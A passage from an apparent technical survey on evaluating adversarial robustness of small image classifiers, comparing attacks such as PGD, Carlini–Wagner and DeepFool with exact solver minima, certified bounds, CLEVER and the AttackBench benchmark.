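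With 100 ReLUs there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so the solver needs a way to rule out many at once. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a variable a that is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. If the ReLU's input z must lie between l (negative) and u (positive), its output y has to satisfy

> y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

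Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and a = 1 forces y to equal z. If a may also take values in between, the problem becomes much easier, and the distance it gives is never greater than the true minimum. Suppose the solver has fixed a few ReLUs and this easier problem gives a distance of 0.12. If there is a known adversarial example at 0.10, the solver can discard every combination that includes those settings.

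Many ReLUs are also known to be always on or always off before the search begins. One of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 4,804 ReLUs, but for L∞ changes of up to 0.1, only about 121 per image could be either on or off. The solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average. A network of the same design trained with PGD had 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds, so the number of ReLUs alone is a poor guide to the difficulty.

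No method is likely to be fast on every network, because deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, as Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. This is a worst-case result, and the solver's speed on some networks shows that particular cases can be much easier.

### Carlini–Wagner compared with the true minimum

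Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex, an earlier solver that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. They started from the distance the Carlini–Wagner attack had found and repeatedly halved the range in which the minimum could lie, until that range was narrower than 0.001.

Their MNIST network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, and its accuracy was 97%. They also trained a second version against PGD. For each network and norm they tried ten images with nine target classes each, but the solver often ran out of time:

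| Network and norm | Cases solved | Carlini–Wagner, mean | True minimum, mean | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six cases are too few to say much about the second row. The first row may not be typical either, because the solver mostly finished on images close to the boundary. The attack's mean distance over all 90 cases in that row was 0.063, one and a half times its mean over the solved cases.

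Some individual errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's distance, so the attack's distance was 43% to 67% too long. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. When they moved the starting image slightly towards the nearest adversarial example, the attack found it, but random starting steps did not help much. Random restarts may therefore protect against local minima less well than one would hope.

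If the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly on that image for others too. On the adversarially trained network, the true L∞ minima for an image of a 9 were 21% to 47% shorter than the distances the attack found. Subtracting a fixed percentage from every distance would not correct the results for such an image.

The attack estimated the ratio between the two networks' distances more accurately than the distances themselves. On the 35 L∞ cases that the solver finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean true distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack's estimate rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated both distances by a similar percentage, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. The exact distances also prove that the training moved the boundary in these cases, which no attack could have proved.

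### Adversarial examples that PGD misses

An exact solver can also check robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image for five MNIST networks, so their error rates are exact. The last column below, calculated from their figures, leaves out images that the network already mislabels:

| Network | L∞ budget | Clean error | Error under PGD | True error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
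|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained with PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

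In the last row, PGD missed more than 40% of the correctly classified images that a change within the budget could make the model misclassify. This error is hard to compare with the Carlini–Wagner errors, although it looks worse, because it depends on how many images have true minima close to the budget. PGD was far more likely to miss those images. An attack that overstates every distance by only 5% would miss every image whose minimum lies between 0.381 and 0.4, so the error in robust accuracy is large if many images fall in that range.

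### The average excess of each attack

Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison, using the solver from Tjeng and colleagues. They trained nine small networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, each with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. For each dataset, they trained three designs in three ways: standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with extra steps that make the networks easier to analyze with the solver. The calculation covered over 2,200 images per dataset and took about 45,000 processor-core hours. A set of attacks with faster settings took about eight hours on a desktop computer.

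The table gives the percentage by which each attack's mean L∞ distance exceeded the true mean, averaged over the nine networks:

| Attack | MNIST, excess | MNIST, R² | CIFAR-10, excess | CIFAR-10, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10.9% | 0.97 | 20.0% | 0.93 |
| PGD | 11.0% | 0.98 | 19.4% | 0.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 0.91 | 10.7% | 0.93 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 0.81 | 509% | 0.17 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.92 | 6.1% | 0.99 |
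| FGSM | 44.4% | 0.76 | 31.8% | 0.85 |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 0.62 | 1,207% | 0.91 |
| Smallest per image | 4.1% | 0.99 | 2.2% | 1.00 |

DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10, although it is among the weakest in most L2 comparisons on larger networks. The CIFAR-10 networks have only one or two hidden layers, so DeepFool's linear approximation of the decision boundary may work unusually well on them.

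The Brendel–Bethge attack's 509% excess on CIFAR-10 comes from the settings Marro and Lombardi intended to be strong. With their faster settings, the excess was 51%. The strong settings used a learning rate a hundred times smaller, which was probably too small for the attack to get close to the minimum. With the faster settings for every attack, the combined excess on CIFAR-10 was 2.0%, slightly lower than the 2.2% in the table, so more computation did not always produce a shorter distance.

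On MNIST, the Brendel–Bethge attack had one of the larger average excesses but contributed the most to the combined result. Removing it raised the combined excess from 4.1% to 6.8%. Removing any other attack raised it to no more than 4.7%, and removing FGSM and uniform noise did not change it. Brendel–Bethge came within 1/255 of the true minimum on 59% of the images, more than any other single attack, but did very badly on some of the rest. An attack's average excess is a poor guide to its value in a set because the combined result uses the smallest distance found for each image, so better results from other attacks replace its bad ones.

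These percentages probably don't carry over to large networks or to defences that mask gradients. DeepFool's error on the Mądry network, for example, was far larger than that of any serious attack with reasonable settings in this table. The CIFAR-10 networks with standard training labelled only 48% to 56% of clean images correctly. Marro and Lombardi left out 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases because the solver could not confirm the minimum, and the attacks may have done worse on those.

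### Ranking images and models by distances that are too long

If an attack's distances were always 10% too long, they would still put images in the right order. R² in the table measures how predictable the error is. It is the share of the variation in one set of distances that is explained by a straight-line fit to the other. A value of 1 means the true distance can be calculated exactly from the attack's.

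R² doesn't measure ranking directly, but a value of 0.99 allows few serious ranking errors. If the errors are normally distributed, two images whose true distances differ by half a standard deviation almost never swap ranks, while images a tenth of a standard deviation apart swap about a quarter of the time. At the Brendel–Bethge attack's R² of 0.81 on MNIST, images half a standard deviation apart swap more than a fifth of the time.

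In an extreme case, uniform noise on CIFAR-10 gave distances about 13 times too long, but with an R² of 0.91 it predicted which images were close to the boundary almost as well as Carlini–Wagner did. On these simple networks, an image that resists random noise usually resists adversarial changes too.

Marro and Lombardi suggest using the fitted line to correct the attack's distances. This requires exact distances already computed for the network, and a corrected distance is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. The correction was also less reliable at the extremes. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, a line meant to lie above 99% of the true distances lay above only 90% of them on new images.

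Comparing models requires something else, namely that the excess is similar on each. With all the attacks combined, it was larger after adversarial training for every one of the six designs:

| Design | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| MNIST B | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| MNIST C | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.1% | 3.1% |

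The attacks therefore made adversarial training look slightly more effective than it was. The bias is at most about 4% here, which is small compared with a fourfold increase in distance. It would matter when comparing two models whose medians differ by only a few per cent.

### Certified lower bounds

A certified lower bound takes much less computation than an exact solution because the proof replaces the network's possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to describe. If the larger set contains no error, the network can't make one, but the network may still be safe if the set does contain an error.

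The quickest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each unit separately. In the network with two ReLUs, a change of up to r can raise either ReLU to r, but the two can never be positive at the same time. Interval arithmetic does not account for this, so its bound allows for both reaching r, which would reduce the lead by 2r. It therefore proves robustness only for changes below 0.2, half the true distance of 0.4.

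Linear programming can take this into account. It limits each ReLU by the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range:

> ReLU(δ) ≤ (r + δ) / 2 and ReLU(−δ) ≤ (r − δ) / 2

The two limits add up to r, so the lead can fall by at most r, and the bound rises to 0.4, the exact value. In a deep network, a loose limit in one layer widens the ranges in the next, so the errors build up.

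Tjeng and colleagues compared several fast lower bounds with the exact minimum on 100 MNIST images and a few small networks. In L∞, the best bound was less than half the true distance, and the gap was larger on deeper networks. These bounds are especially weak on networks that were not trained with them in mind.

A lower bound and an attack can bracket the true median as well as a single distance. Suppose the results for five images are:

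| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified lower bound | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Attack | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The true median must lie between 0.05 and 0.11. If attacks on this network are about 10% too long and bounds about 50% too short, as on an ordinary network, the true median is close to 0.10, above the midpoint of 0.08. This reasoning assumes that the attack works properly, so it can't determine the true median for a model like ABS, where gradients were hard to compute and the lower bound was less than a third of the attacks' distance.

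Robust accuracy also has upper and lower bounds, and the gap between them can depend more on how a network was trained than on its size. For one MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues could only place the true error at an L∞ budget of 0.1 between 14.4% and 30.8%. For a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, trained for certification, they narrowed the error at a budget of 8/255 to between 77.3% and 77.6%. However, that network mislabels 73% of clean images.

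### The CLEVER estimate

CLEVER estimates a lower bound for networks on which a certified one would be too loose or too slow. It starts from a limit on how fast the correct class's lead can fall. If the gradient of the lead has an L2 norm of at most K everywhere within a distance R of the image, no change shorter than this can alter the label:

> min( lead / K, R )

In the earlier linear example, the lead is 0.9 and the gradient's norm is 2.8 everywhere, so the bound is 0.32, which is also the exact distance. With several rival classes, the overall bound is the smallest of the bounds for each class.

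The largest gradient norm is hard to find for a deep network, so CLEVER estimates it from samples. It computes the gradient at many random points around the image, divides the points into batches and keeps the largest norm from each batch. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed, so CLEVER fits one of the theory's distributions to them and uses that distribution's upper limit as K.

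The result is an estimate, not a proven bound. If the estimate of K from the samples is 2.8, but the gradient reaches 5.6 in a small unsampled region, CLEVER gives 0.32 when the real guarantee is only 0.16. The result can also be much shorter than the true minimum distance, because the steepest region may not lie on the way to the boundary.

Gradient masking affects CLEVER as well. If a defence rounds every pixel to a few levels, the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point. The estimated K is then close to zero, and CLEVER returns the full radius R even if the boundary is much closer. Agreement between CLEVER and a gradient-based attack is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

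### AttackBench

On large networks, Cinà and colleagues compare each attack with the best result that any attack has found. Their benchmark, AttackBench, covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. The team ran these implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks with all 10,000 test images, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images.

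Each attack may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. AttackBench places a wrapper around the network that counts the passes and records the closest adversarial example. After the last allowed pass, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without an error but can't improve its result. Fixed-budget attacks must divide their passes among ten values of ε, first doubling or halving it and then narrowing the range.

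The score compares robustness curves. The best curve uses the per-sample minimum over all the attacks. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this curve reaches zero, and draw a box as wide as ε₀ and as high as the clean accuracy. The score is

> (area of box − area under attack's curve) / (area of box − area under best curve)

With a clean accuracy of 0.9 and ε₀ = 2, the area of the box is 1.8. If the area under the best curve is 0.6 and the area under the attack's curve is 0.9, the score is (1.8 − 0.9) / (1.8 − 0.6) = 0.75. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

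The area under a curve is a mean distance, so the score of 0.75 in this example means that the attack's mean distance is 50% too long, rather than 25% or 33%. The score also depends on the single most robust image, because that image sets ε₀. If one image out of 10,000 had a best distance of 4 instead of 2, the box would double to 3.6. The two areas would barely change as long as the attack found nearly all its examples within 2, but the score would rise to 0.9.

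#### Results on CIFAR-10

These are some of the L2 scores in per cent, with the library in brackets. The means for Carlini–Wagner and FAB are calculated from the scores on the five networks:

| Attack | Standard | Certified defence | Adversarial training 1 | Masked gradients | Adversarial training 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
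| Carlini–Wagner (AdvLib) | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner (TorchAttacks) | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

The mean depends heavily on the choice of networks. FAB almost completely failed on the network with masked gradients, but its mean on the other four was 94.0, close to DDN's 95.3. Without that network, DeepFool's mean was still only 50.5. DeepFool used fewer than 200 of its 2,000 passes on four of the five networks, so its low scores partly reflect how early it stops.

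The five versions of Carlini–Wagner had means between 64.8 and 81.8, so a comparison of DDN with only one of them could show a moderate or a very large difference, depending on the version. Some versions of Carlini–Wagner and FAB compute the gradients of two logits separately, although one backward pass could give the gradient of their difference. They therefore need more passes per step and run out of budget sooner.

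Nearly all of the best-scoring attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step, and none of them uses a fixed step size.

#### Faults in the software

The largest gap between two versions of one attack was on ImageNet, where APGD scored 95.9 in L2 in the AdvLib library but 36.2 in its inventors' code. In L∞ the scores were 97 and 39.1. Cinà and colleagues point out that the inventors' code used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default. The loss may not explain the whole gap, because on CIFAR-10 the inventors' version had a slightly higher mean L2 score than AdvLib's.

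The ART library's version of APGD scored 25.6 in L1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9 for the original. ART starts from five random points by default instead of one, which uses up the budget before the search reaches small values of ε. The extra starts might have helped if there were no limit on computation.

Some of the code crashed. The original Brendel–Bethge code stops if it can't find a misclassified starting point for every image, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN can fail with an indexing error. Foolbox's version of Brendel–Bethge ran, but its mean L2 score was only 30.9. On three of the five networks it averaged zero backward passes, so it apparently never got past looking for a starting point. The few images it "fooled" on those networks were probably ones that the network already mislabelled. The mean of 30.9 therefore doesn't measure how well the attack follows the boundary. On the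 one network where it usually found a starting point, it scored 78.5.

#### Limits of the score

Even the best curve consists of upper bounds. If the area under the true curve in the worked example were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the attack's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.64 without any change in the attack. Every new attack that finds shorter distances can lower the older scores this way. The UG100 dataset, released by Marro and Lombardi, avoids this problem for small networks because it includes the exact minima.

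The budget favours attacks that converge quickly. Carlini–Wagner with nine values of c and 10,000 iterations for each would need up to 180,000 passes, 90 times the limit, so Cinà and colleagues shortened its search to fit. An attack can therefore score low because it is slow, even if it would eventually find a very short distance. They left the other settings at their defaults, which also disadvantages attacks that need tuning.

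AttackBench leaves out attacks that don't use gradients, including label-only attacks, though its creators plan to add them. This matters most on the network with masked gradients, whose defence keeps only the k largest values in each layer. Against this defence, Tramèr and colleagues needed 20,000 random changes to estimate a single slope, which is at least ten times AttackBench's whole budget. APGD scored 95.8 in L2 on this network, so it came close to the best of the attacks tested, but all of them may have stopped far from the true minimum.
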